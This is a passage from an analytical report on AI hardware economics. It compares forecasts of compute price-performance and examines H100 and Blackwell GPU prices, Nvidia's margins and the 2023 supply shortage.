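| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 [2.24–2.72] | 2.31 [2.14–2.51] |
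| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 [1.54–3.13] | 2.00 [1.69–2.43] |
| Best at each date, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 [2.54–3.52] | 2.69 [2.40–3.30] |
| All with 16-bit data, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 [1.69–3.62] | 2.91 [1.94–5.83] |

The "best" GPUs are those with the highest speed per dollar in each month. This selection is the closest to AI Impacts' method and gives the slowest trend. The machine learning GPUs come from an earlier Epoch AI survey of 75 papers on milestone models. The papers named 42 different GPUs, of which 26 were in the price data.

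Epoch AI preferred a doubling time of 2.5 years to the faster figure because the machine learning trend partly reflects which GPUs researchers bought. They used GPUs of middling value in the early years and some of the best later. Switching from an average GPU to a leading one gives more speed per dollar even if the market has not improved. With only 26 GPUs, the difference from the overall trend was also not statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded from the data that doubling times below 2 years or above 3 were implausible, and that about 2.5 years accurately described the previous 15 years.

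This result counts against Barnett's expectation that prices would halve only every three to four years. He had cited the Median Group for a halving time of 3.5 years, but Epoch AI lists that group's estimate as 1.5 years. Epoch AI also reports finding problems in the group's estimates, which the Median Group then corrected. The trend for the best GPUs at each date still gives Barnett's position some support, since its interval reaches 3.5 years.

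The narrow interval around 2.46 years probably overstates how precisely anyone knew the trend. The 470 models come from only three manufacturers, and many share a design, so they are not 470 independent pieces of evidence. The fit also gives a new data-centre chip the same weight as any other GPU, although a handful of such chips do most of the training of large models. To check for bias from missing prices, the researchers repeated the fit for speed alone on 1,848 GPUs and got almost the same trend, which suggests that the GPUs with known prices improved at a representative rate.

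### What the 32-bit trend left out

Epoch AI used FP32 because it had the most data for that format and found no significant difference between the FP32 and FP16 trends. But the FP16 interval, 1.69 to 3.62 years, includes doubling times well below and well above 2.46 years, so the data could not show that the two trends were the same.

The FP32 speeds also exclude tensor cores, so the trend misses most of what AI developers gained from the A100.

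*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and counts tensor cores as soon as they become available. Speed per dollar grew by 40.8 percent a year in FP16, doubling every 2.0 years, and by 31.3 percent a year in FP32 (which includes TF32 from the A100 on), doubling every 2.5 years. For speed alone, the FP16 doubling time was 1.43 years, about half of Epoch AI's 2.91. The size of this gap suggests that Epoch AI's 16-bit data covered mainly the general-purpose units, although the two studies also differ in the chips and years they include.

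The 2026 study's FP16 trend, which counts tensor cores, includes a gain that could happen only once, like the jump in Bergal's data. Nvidia's chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the study uses FP32 speeds for those earlier chips. The trend therefore includes the introduction of 16-bit units in 2016 and of tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten. A forecaster who extrapolates the 2.0-year trend assumes that designers will keep finding changes of similar size.

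The close match between Epoch AI's 2.46 years and Cotra's 2.5 therefore supports her forecast less than it seems to, because the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI measured past FP32 speed per dollar. Cotra forecast the useful computation per dollar in AI training, including a sixfold gain from chips designed for deep learning. If FP32 speed per dollar had kept doubling every 2.46 years and specialised chips had added the full sixfold gain within a decade, useful computation per dollar would have risen 100-fold in ten years, doubling every 1.5 years. In practice, the circuits behind the two gains compete for space on the chip, so the gains may not multiply fully. But someone who accepted both the FP32 trend and Cotra's reasoning about specialised chips should have expected faster progress than she forecast.

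### The tournament's lower and slower forecast

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, produced much more pessimistic forecasts. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risks or related fields. One question was what the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor would be by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About 31 superforecasters answered it.

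Hadshar and the institute converted the median answers into FLOP per dollar, which gave 7 × 10^17 for 2024, between a sixth and a fifth of Cotra's revised value for 2025. The forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years, an increase of about 80-fold in FLOP per dollar, to 5.7 × 10^19. Cotra's revised level and rate, without her ceiling, give about 3.9 × 10^21 for 2050, nearly 70 times as much.

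The tournament's participants forecast the retail price of a chip at release, whereas Cotra estimated what a large company paid for the computation in a training run. Hadshar argues that this explains most of the difference in level between the tournament's figures and Cotra's, because big buyers pay two to three times less. She attributes the tournament's slower near-term rate to gains that its question did not cover, such as lower precision and chips that do more arithmetic for each number they move. For the later decades, the main disagreement was over new technologies such as optical computing.

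The difference in prices can't fully explain the low level. Cotra applied the discount to a rental price, and a buyer with steady work for a chip usually gets more computation per dollar than a renter. Even at list price, an A100 in a DGX server delivered about 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic in 2020, more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. Bergal's best consumer GPU of 2017 had already reached twice their figure, counting only the price of the bare card.

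A simpler reason is that many participants started from old data. Many forecasters used only the Wikipedia article on the cost of computing that the question linked to, which was out of date and left out Nvidia's dedicated AI hardware. In one team, five of the eight forecasters relied on faulty data, and the team concluded in its summary that its forecast was faulty for every date. Some participants predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. Another team said its answers rested on "limited arguments" and "erroneous inputs".

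The participants also gave substantive reasons for expecting slow progress, such as the slower fall in prices since 2010, physical limits on transistors and the risk of a war over Taiwan. One team cited a trend of tenfold improvement in price-performance per decade. That is a doubling every three years, considerably faster than the 4.1 years that the median forecasts imply.

Errors in the starting level make the 4.1-year halving time hard to interpret. If the forecasters had set 2024 at 2.9 × 10^18, the value on Cotra's revised path, and kept their 2050 answer, the implied halving time would be 6 years. But if they reached their 2050 answer by multiplying a present-day figure by an expected gain, correcting the starting level would raise both numbers and leave the halving time at 4.1 years. The medians alone don't show which is closer to how the forecasters reasoned.

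### CSET's constant price

Lohn and Musser asked how long the computation in the largest training runs could keep doubling every 3.4 months, as it had since 2012. Their first estimate assumed that the price of computation would stay constant. Their baseline was Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for AI. At its maximum speed, it took about 57 hours and $450 to perform one petaFLOP/s-day, the computation done in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a twentieth of Cotra's revised value for 2025, even though it assumes full utilisation.

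They gave several reasons for doubting that prices were falling. Wikipedia's record of the cheapest computation showed no improvement since 2017. Amazon had not changed the price of one line of GPU servers since 2017, and Google had barely changed its GPU prices since 2019. The A100 offered only 5 percent more FP32 speed per dollar than the V100. They thought prices might even rise, because a chip shortage had pushed GPUs to two or three times their retail price.

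This evidence is weak for AI training. A cloud provider can keep the price of an old chip constant while customers move to a better one, so the price of computation can fall without any change in listed prices. The 5 percent figure is correct, but at the same two prices, 16-bit tensor arithmetic improved 2.1-fold. Lohn and Musser noted that lower precision let new processors train two to three times as fast as in 2017, but they counted this gain separately because they expected the technique to reach its limits soon.

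For their own question, the price assumption hardly matters. They calculated when a training run on the trend would cost more than the whole output of the American economy:

| Computation per dollar | Date when one run costs more than US GDP |
|---|---|
| Constant | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 |

Demand for computation that doubles every 3.4 months grows more than elevenfold a year, while hardware that doubles its computation per dollar every two years improves by only 41 percent a year. Even if computation per dollar doubled every year, the cost of continuing the trend would exceed US GDP before 2030. Lohn and Musser concluded that growth in training computation would have to slow within a few years and had perhaps already slowed.

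Later data did show slower growth. Hadshar cites an analysis with a doubling time of about six months instead of 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of final training runs had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Adding the 0.12 orders of magnitude a year from Epoch AI's GPU trend gives 0.62, about a fifth of it from hardware. So over short periods, an error in the hardware trend matters much less than an error in spending. But spending can't triple every year for decades, so the price of computation becomes more important in a long forecast like Cotra's.

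### A forecast from physical limits

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* based its forecast for the later years on the physics of transistors, the switches that make up chips. Past trends can't continue once a transistor is about as small as an atom, so the researchers estimated when that would happen and how fast a GPU would be by then.

They first looked for the features that best explained the FP32 speeds of 1,948 GPUs. Two were enough to account for 95 percent of the variation (in logarithms): the number of cores, or general-purpose arithmetic units, and the process size, a manufacturer's label such as "7 nanometres" that tracks the size of the transistors. The fitted relation is:

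log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size in nm)

According to this equation, doubling the number of cores raises speed by about 89 percent, and halving the process size raises it by another 32 percent. Smaller transistors also help indirectly, because more cores then fit on a chip.

The researchers extended the trends in both features and added two limits. They assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, slightly wider than a silicon atom, and that the limit was probably between that size and 3 nanometres. Once transistors stopped shrinking, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors per core, but only down to a minimum. The lowest number in the data was 600,000. Since neither limit is known exactly, the researchers ran the projection 1,000 times with different values.

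In the median projection for leading GPUs, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stops growing around 2033. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32, which is 5 to 50 times the speed of the A100. The model leaves out three-dimensional chips and entirely different technologies such as optical computing, so the projected limit applies only to GPUs built without them.

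The forecast also leaves out tensor cores, which matter a great deal for AI. The A100 of 2020 already reached 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit tensor arithmetic, above the lower end of the predicted plateau. The forecast is therefore of little use for predicting how fast AI chips can become through specialised circuits and lower precision.

Epoch AI also put the plateau at 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and a three-year life. These figures appear to mistakenly omit the division by the GPU's price, since a GPU running at 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 10^22 operations in three years. At the DGX price of $24,875 per GPU and 50 percent utilisation, the plateau would be about 2 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in FP32. If 16-bit tensor arithmetic stayed 16 times as fast as FP32, as on the A100, the 16-bit plateau would be 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar.

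With the corrected range, the physical limits look far more restrictive than Cotra's ceiling of 10^24. If FLOP per dollar started at her revised level in 2025 and doubled every 2.5 years, it would reach the top of the 16-bit range around 2032. This assumes that GPU prices stay constant, but they could fall once new designs stop making old ones obsolete. Buyers could also use each chip for longer, as Cotra had expected and Epoch AI acknowledged. In a comment on *Predicting GPU Performance*, the modellers said they had originally wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found it hard to estimate how prices would change.

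## The H100: purchase prices, Nvidia's margin and the 2023 shortage

Nvidia began shipping the H100 in October 2022, about 2.4 years after it announced the A100. The H100 was 3.2 times as fast in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so at an unchanged price the doubling time of price-performance would have been 1.4 years. But the H100 cost 36 to 150 percent more than the A100, depending on the prices compared. This gives a doubling time of two to seven years, so Cotra's forecast of 2.5 years can look slightly pessimistic or far too optimistic.

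### Why there was no list price

The DGX A100 server, which started at $199,000 in 2020, may have been Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a list price, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip sales. Nvidia (2022) gave no price in the DGX H100 data sheet and told buyers to contact a sales representative.

Nvidia made the H100 as a PCIe card, which fits an ordinary server, and as a faster SXM module, the kind developers use for training. It generally sold SXM modules only on boards of four or eight, so most buyers could not order just one. In *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, a market survey that draws on conversations with cloud executives, Pascal (2023) put SXM at 70 to 80 percent of H100 demand. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro built the boards into servers and added their own margin. Any price for a single SXM module is therefore an estimate based on the price of a board or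 server, or on Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia also bundled the hardware with software and support and gave some buyers discounts, so two customers could pay quite different amounts for the same chips. The H100 came with a five-year software licence, for which Nvidia normally charged $8,000 per processor socket, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA* (2022) reported. Buyers of a DGX H100 had to take $100,000 of support, but startups in one Nvidia programme got about $50,000 off.

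### What buyers paid

Epoch AI uses a price for the H100 module, without its server, of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. These are roughly the midpoints of ranges: $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

The most direct evidence of the H100's average price is Jensen Huang's statement in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, though both numbers look rounded. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, or closer to $30,000 per GPU. Both averages include the H200, a 2024 version of the H100 with more memory that probably cost about $4,000 more, so the H100 alone must have sold for slightly less.

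SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gave lower H100 prices of about $24,000 in May 2023 and $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024, after Nvidia had reportedly cut its prices. Epoch AI found no other report of a price as low as $24,000 in mid-2023. It set its own later estimates higher, partly because Nvidia's revenue per chip includes some server parts.

Server prices varied even more:

| Server with eight H100s | Per server | Per GPU |
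|---|---|---|
| DGX H100, Nvidia's selling price, May 2023 | $270,000 | $33,750 |
| Servers from other makers, mid-2023 | $300,000–380,000 | $37,500–47,500 |
| DGX H100 without support, mid-2023 | $360,000 | $45,000 |
| DGX H100 with required support, mid-2023 | $460,000 | $57,500 |
| DGX H100, reported release price | $482,000 | $60,250 |

The lowest figure comes from SemiAnalysis's *AI Server Cost Analysis* (Patel and Wong, 2023). The highest comes from Wikipedia's *Nvidia DGX* and is converted from £379,000. The other three come from Pascal, who also reported that customers ordered even Nvidia's own DGX servers through another company. His $360,000 may therefore include a reseller's margin that the $270,000 leaves out. The reported release price is close to his figure with support, so it may also include support.

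Epoch AI lists the H100's release price as $34,000. This is almost exactly one-eighth of $270,000, so it probably includes the server, like the prices Epoch AI uses to compare generations. That would explain why it is higher than Epoch AI's $30,000 price for the module.

Buyers who could not wait paid more. Van Houten (2023) reported in *Nvidia*, a short June article for *TIME*, that H100s were fetching $40,000 on eBay. TechRadar's *Top Nvidia graphics cards are on eBay now* found at least eight listed at about $40,000 to $46,000, and some sellers asking as little as $36,000. *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives a range of $40,000 to $51,000 for second-hand cards that had originally cost around $33,000, a premium of 21 to 55 percent. These were asking prices for small numbers of cards, so they are weak evidence of what a developer paid for thousands, but they suggest that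 Nvidia could have charged more than it did.

### The gain over the A100

Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that the H100's price-performance was only 1.27 times the A100's in the first quarter of 2023. On a scale where the H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the H100 scored 0.80 that quarter and the A100 scored 0.63. The scale's use of bit-operations per second doesn't explain this surprisingly small gain, because the H100 is also 3.17 times as fast as the A100 by that measure.

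The small gain comes from the prices. Epoch AI used $30,000 for the H100, and its chip sales data value the A100 at $12,000 throughout 2022 and 2023:

3.17 ÷ (30,000 ÷ 12,000) = 1.27

The $12,000 is a late price for the A100. Epoch AI based its range of $10,000 to $15,000 mainly on reports from 2023, when the A100 was about to go out of production and the H100 was scarce. Two chips on sale at the same time tend to offer similar value for money, because otherwise few people would buy the worse one. The 1.27-fold gain therefore reflects the options buyers had in early 2023 and is a poor measure of progress since 2020.

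Nvidia did not publish a price for the A100 module in 2020, but it would have been about $15,000 if GPUs made up a typical share of the DGX A100's price. On that estimate, price-performance improved 1.6-fold between the launches of the A100 and the H100.

Comparing DGX servers doesn't require that estimate, because Nvidia published the A100 server's price. The table uses each chip's dense 16-bit speed and a 2.4-year gap. It leaves out the H100's faster 8-bit mode, which the A100 lacks.

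| Prices compared | A100 | H100 | Gain per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, both at 2023 prices | $12,000 | $30,000 | 1.27 | 7.0 |
| Modules, A100 at estimated 2020 price | $15,000 | $30,000 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| DGX servers, with H100 support | $24,875 | $57,500 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| DGX servers, Pascal's price without support | $24,875 | $45,000 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| DGX servers, Patel and Wong's price | $24,875 | $33,750 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

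One reason the lowest server price gives a much larger gain than the module prices do, besides the date of the A100's price, is that the rest of the server did not get more expensive. Excluding $12,000 for each chip, the DGX A100 cost about $12,900 per GPU. In SemiAnalysis's breakdown of the $270,000 H100 server, the eight GPUs account for $195,000, leaving about $9,400 per GPU for everything else. The price of the whole server therefore rose by a smaller percentage than the price of the chips.

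The two H100 prices are also inconsistent. If the module cost $30,000 and the server cost $33,750 per GPU, only $3,750 per GPU would be left for the processors, two terabytes of memory, storage, network cards and assembly. Using SemiAnalysis's module price of about $24,400 raises the gain to 1.6-fold against the A100's 2023 price and almost 2-fold against the estimated 2020 price. Epoch AI valued every H100 at $25,000 in its data from January 2026, which would have given a gain of 1.5-fold instead of 1.27-fold.

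The server comparison without support seems the fairest, since it covers the same kind of product at each launch and a developer needs the server anyway. It gives a doubling time of two to three years. Three years may be closer to what customers experienced, because $199,000 was a public price for the A100 server and Pascal's $360,000 is what a customer could expect to pay for its successor. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, which was high in 2021 and 2022, so the gain in real terms was somewhat larger.

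In an early test cited by Pascal, the H100 trained models about 2.3 times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, less than the 3.2 times implied by their peak speeds. That reduces the H100's advantage in performance per dollar to between 1.3 and 1.7 times at server prices and eliminates it at the 2023 module prices. An executive at one cloud company told Pascal that the two chips looked about equal in price-performance for training. A deep learning researcher disagreed, estimating that the H100 was up to three times as efficient at 1.5 to 2 times the cost. Those figures imply at most a twofold gain per dollar for the chip, but the researcher put the gain for a whole system at four to five times. New chips often get faster as programmers tune their software, so the 2.3-fold result may understate the H100's speed advantage over its lifetime.

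### Production cost and Nvidia's margin

The H100 sold for far more than it cost to make. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* reports that the financial firm Raymond James estimated the production cost at $3,320 per chip. At a street price of $25,000 to $30,000, that implies a gross margin of 87 to 89 percent. The article cautions that nobody outside the firm knew how detailed the analysis was. At Epoch AI's figure of $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the chip's 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory would cost $800 to $1,600, about a quarter to a half of the estimate, which makes the total at least plausible.

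Nvidia's margin on a whole server was lower. Patel and Wong estimated its gross profit at almost $190,000 on a DGX H100 that sold for $270,000, or about 70 percent. Combining this with the Raymond James estimate gives a rough division of the price:

| Part of the price | Per server | Per GPU | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the eight H100s | $26,600 | $3,300 | 10% |
| All other parts and assembly | $53,400 | $6,700 | 20% |
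| Nvidia's gross profit | $190,000 | $23,800 | 70% |

The division between the first two rows is uncertain because the two estimates come from different analysts. The network between servers would add about $7,900 per GPU, based on the cost shares that Cottier and colleagues found for large training runs. Cooling and power are extra.

Nvidia's margins on single chips are higher than its overall margin. Epoch AI makes this point about Blackwell, noting that Nvidia sells most of its chips inside larger assemblies, probably at lower margins. Nvidia's accounts give its average margin across everything it sells. The table combines figures from Nvidia (2023), Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* and its results for fiscal 2025.

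| Fiscal year, ending in January | Leading AI chip | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A100 | 26.9 | 64.9% |
| 2023 | A100, then H100 | 27.0 | 56.9% |
| 2024 | H100 | 60.9 | 72.7% |
| 2025 | H100 and H200 | 130.5 | 75.0% |

Nvidia's low margin in fiscal 2023 is a poor measure of what it earned on the A100, because the company wrote down unsold stock that year. The margin recovered in fiscal 2024 mainly because the data-centre business grew, led by Hopper, though Nvidia's finance chief also named smaller write-downs as a reason. It reached 76.0 percent in the last quarter of that year.

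Tom's Hardware points out that the price also has to cover research and development, which a production-cost estimate leaves out. Those costs help explain the size of the margin, but not much of its increase. In fiscal 2024, Nvidia's revenue grew by 126 percent, while its operating expenses, excluding stock-based pay and one-off items, grew by only 13 percent. Most of the additional gross profit became operating profit.

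### The H100 at the A100's margin

In January 2023, Epoch AI suggested adjusting retail prices by Nvidia's profit margin to get a lower bound on the cost of hardware. A milder version of this adjustment asks what the H100 would have cost if Nvidia had kept the margin it earned on the A100. The price follows from the production cost and the margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Nvidia did not disclose its margin on the A100 or the H100, so this estimate uses company-wide margins of 64.9 percent for the A100, from fiscal 2022, and 76.0 percent for the H100, from the last quarter of fiscal 2024. At a 76.0 percent margin, a $30,000 H100 would cost 30,000 × 0.24 = $7,200 to produce. At a 64.9 percent margin, it would sell for 7,200 ÷ 0.351 ≈ $20,500, or 32 percent less.

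The $7,200 is more than twice the Raymond James estimate of $3,320, because Nvidia's reported costs cover more than making modules. The ratio between the two margins is the important figure here. Applying the A100's company-wide margin to the Raymond James estimate would mix a narrow definition of cost with a margin based on a broad one, and would give a price of about $9,500.

A price cut of 32 percent adds 0.55 of a doubling to the gain between the two chips, whichever prices one starts from:

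| Prices compared | H100 price, actual → at A100's margin | Doubling time (years), actual → at A100's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Modules, both at 2023 prices | $30,000 → $20,500 | 7.0 → 2.7 |
| Modules, A100 at estimated 2020 price | $30,000 → $20,500 | 3.6 → 2.0 |
| DGX servers, Pascal's price without support | $45,000 → $30,800 | 3.0 → 1.8 |
| DGX servers, Patel and Wong's price | $33,750 → $23,100 | 2.0 → 1.4 |

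Calculated from server prices, the doubling time shortens by seven months to a little over a year. Based on the A100's estimated 2020 price, the module's price doubled from the A100 to the H100. Nvidia's higher margin multiplied the price by 1.46 and the higher production cost multiplied it by 1.37, so the margin accounts for slightly more than half of the increase.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the margin. Data-centre products made up 56 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2023 and 83 percent by the end of fiscal 2024. They seem to earn higher margins than gaming cards, so the company's average margin would have risen even if Nvidia had not raised its markup on any product. The A100's margin was therefore probably higher than 64.9 percent. Patel and Wong's estimate also suggests a smaller effect. If Nvidia earned only 70 percent on a DGX H100, a margin of 64.9 percent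 would lower the price to about $28,500 per GPU and shorten the doubling time from 2.0 to 1.6 years.

### The shortage of 2023

Nvidia could raise its margin partly because customers wanted far more H100s than it could deliver. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first H100s shipped. In a March 2023 press release, Nvidia (2023) described "surging demand" from generative AI, but cloud providers still had little to offer. Oracle announced limited availability, Microsoft had a private preview and Amazon had not yet launched its service. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue rose from $3.6 billion at the start of 2023 to $18.4 billion a year later.

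Supply also grew quickly during the shortage. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold the following numbers of H100s, leaving out the versions it made for China:

| Quarter | H100s sold (from 2024, including H200s) |
|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 32,000 |
| Q1 2023 | 57,000 |
| Q2 2023 | 151,000 |
| Q3 2023 | 260,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 422,000 |
| Q1 2024 | 551,000 |
| Q2 2024 | 649,000 |

In August 2023, Pascal estimated that the largest buyers might want about 432,000 H100s in total, worth $15 billion, though he called the numbers guesses. Nvidia sold roughly twice as many that year, and customers were still waiting for H100s at the end of 2023.

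The bottleneck was in the later steps of production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, mounts each GPU and its memory side by side on a piece of silicon, a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). In September 2023, TSMC's chairman Mark Liu said the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not of AI chips, and that he expected it to last about a year and a half (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023). He said demand for the process had suddenly tripled (TrendForce, *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up*, 2023). TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024.

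High-bandwidth memory was the second constraint. It consists of stacked memory chips, is hard to manufacture, and comes mostly from three companies. Pascal thought Nvidia bought all or most of the H100's memory from one of them, SK Hynix.

Even with enough capacity, Nvidia could not have responded immediately. *Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023) follows an imaginary order through the supply chain. Nvidia orders in March, TSMC makes and packages the chips, Foxconn builds the modules and Wistron assembles them into boards of eight. Nvidia ships the boards in July, a server maker builds and installs the machines, and a cloud company starts renting them out in November. The example deliberately exaggerates the delays, but Pascal heard a similar figure of six months from the start of production to a finished H100.

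#### Allocation and waiting times

Pascal thought Nvidia was raising prices "to some extent" in response to the shortage, but that who got H100s ultimately depended on which customers Nvidia preferred. Nvidia gave each cloud company an allocation and wanted to know who would use the chips. A cloud company could get more by bringing in a customer that Nvidia found promising, or by committing to a larger order with more money up front. Pascal speculated that Nvidia favoured cloud companies that weren't designing competing chips. CoreWeave, a young cloud company in which Nvidia had invested, got more H100s than Google Cloud.

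The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft each bought up to 150,000 H100s, while Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent each got about 50,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia AI and HPC GPU sales reportedly approached half a million units*. Server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, however, could not get enough chips to fill their orders, and some customers faced waits of up to 52 weeks.

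Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia executive, played down the idea of a shortage and said that cloud companies had sold much of their H100 capacity in advance. A startup looking for thousands of chips faced the same difficulty either way. One cloud executive told Pascal that scarcity led companies that saw GPUs as a competitive advantage to buy more than they needed, which made GPUs scarcer still.

The shortage eased in early 2024, well before Liu's date. By mid-February, the wait for an H100 had fallen to three or four months, according to TechPowerUp, which also cited reports that some companies had cut their orders and others had unused hardware. TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 AI GPU lead times improve* later put the wait at 8 to 12 weeks. Nvidia's finance chief also reported shorter lead times for some components in the quarter to January 2024.

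In China, where American export controls banned the H100, resellers sold off their stocks before the H200, a better chip, arrived. The price of an H100 server fell to 2.7 or 2.8 million yuan, about $380,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China*. That was still about the top of the range that Pascal had given in mid-2023 for legally sold servers from makers other than Nvidia.

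### A temporary markup or the true price

The markup may have been a scarcity rent, the extra profit a seller earns while supply can't keep up with demand. If so, the engineering stayed on or ahead of schedule, and the price hid the progress for a while. At the A100's margin, the H100 would have beaten a 2.5-year doubling time on three of the four price comparisons, which supports this reading. SemiAnalysis also put an H100 server at $270,000 in 2023 and at $190,000 for the largest cloud companies in 2025. This 30 percent drop is about the same as the reduction from applying the A100's margin.

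But Nvidia's margin rose from 72.7 percent in fiscal 2024 to 75.0 percent in fiscal 2025, although customers could by then get H100s within a few months. If scarcity had caused the high margin, the margin should have fallen. By the time the server price had fallen by 30 percent, Blackwell was on sale, and chips lose value when a successor arrives, as the A100 did. The largest buyers may also have paid less than the general price all along.

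Something other than the 2023 bottleneck must have kept the margin high. One likely cause is the difficulty of switching away from Nvidia. An executive told Pascal that moving to AMD's GPUs took development time, even if only two months, and could let a competitor get to market first. An engineer thought two months was a gross exaggeration. Another executive asked who would risk almost $300 million on 10,000 chips from a less proven supplier. Other shortages also followed, and by late 2025 high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production.

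The other reading uses the full purchase price, including Nvidia's profit, because Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford a given amount of computation. Her model also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow many times over. In a market with one dominant seller, that much new spending would fairly predictably raise the seller's margin, so her forecast should have allowed for the effect on prices.

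For the 2020s, this second reading is better, because the high margin has lasted for years and developers have paid it. It matters less for a forecast that runs to 2050. At a 76 percent margin, the price is already 4.2 times the production cost. Nvidia would have to raise its margin to about 84 percent to slow progress by the same amount again, and to almost 89 percent to do so a third time. A rising margin can set price-performance back once by about half a doubling, or 1.4 years at Cotra's rate, but it can't keep reducing the growth rate. If competition later pushed the margin back down, buyers would regain that half-doubling.

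Companies that design their own chips avoid most of Nvidia's markup. Google has its TPUs made through Broadcom and pays the production cost plus Broadcom's smaller margin. In Epoch AI's sales data, the TPU v5e of late 2023 cost Google about $2,700 and had a fifth of the H100's bit-operations per second. Google therefore paid about $13,600 for the computing power of one H100, less than half of what Nvidia's customers paid. The same computing power from Amazon's Trainium2 cost about $6,000 in early 2024.

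These figures understate the cost of in-house chips because they leave out what Google and Amazon spent on design. Epoch AI notes that Google paid for several generations of development before it had cheap computation. An outside customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin. The saving is therefore largest for a company that trains its own models on enough chips to spread the design cost. In 2023, Google and very few other developers fit that description.

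## The Blackwell generation: what buyers paid and what they got

Blackwell reached buyers in the last quarter of 2024, two years after the first H100s. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, each Blackwell GPU does 16-bit arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as an H100. It cost roughly a quarter more than an H100 had in 2023, so buyers got about twice as much computation per dollar. Speed per unit area of silicon improved much less, but Nvidia put twice as much silicon into each GPU without doubling the price.

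### Two dies in one package

TSMC makes the H100 and Blackwell chips on versions of the same manufacturing process, so Nvidia could not fit many more transistors into the same area. The H100's die (its piece of silicon) was already close to the size limit, so Nvidia put two dies in each Blackwell package and added more memory.

The table compares the B200 with the H100, using dense 16-bit speed throughout.

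| Measure | B200 relative to H100 |
|---|---|
| Speed per GPU | 2.3 |
| Memory | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.3 |
| Power | 1.4 |
| Speed per watt | 1.6 |
| Speed per die | 1.1 |
| Speed per dollar of production cost | 1.2 |
| Speed per dollar of purchase price | 2.1 |

Speed per GPU depends on how much silicon Nvidia puts in a package. Putting four dies in a Blackwell package instead of two would have doubled it again, even if each die cost as much as before. Nvidia has also wavered over whether "GPU" means the package or the die. Speed per die and speed per dollar do not depend on that definition. The first measures what the engineers gained from a given amount of silicon, and the second measures what the buyer gained.

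Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to produce, while Raymond James estimated $3,320 for an H100. By these estimates, production cost nearly doubled, and speed per dollar of production cost rose only about 20 percent. The estimates come from different analysts, and the one for the H100 may be too low. If an H100 cost $4,500 to make, the gain would be 60 percent, still well below the gain in speed per dollar of purchase price.

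The rest of the gain came from a lower markup. At the gross margin of about 80 percent that Epoch AI inferred, a B200 sold for about $32,000 and earned Nvidia a gross profit of $25,600. The Raymond James estimate implies a gross profit of about $26,700 on an H100 sold at $30,000. Nvidia thus earned roughly the same amount on each module, while the buyer got more than twice the speed. In the previous generation, by contrast, Nvidia's margin rose, so buyers received only part of the benefit of the engineering improvements.

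The B200's 180 gigabytes of memory cost $3,200, or about $18 per gigabyte, and account for half its production cost. The GB300, a later Blackwell model, has 288 gigabytes per GPU, which would cost about $5,100 at the same price per gigabyte. If nothing else changed, the GPU would cost $8,300 to make, and memory would account for about 60 percent of that. Even this estimate may be too low, because memory is in short supply. Epoch AI quotes a Micron executive who in December 2025 called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years in the industry. A growing share of a GPU's cost therefore depends on memory prices, which can rise even while the arithmetic circuits improve.

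### Purchase prices

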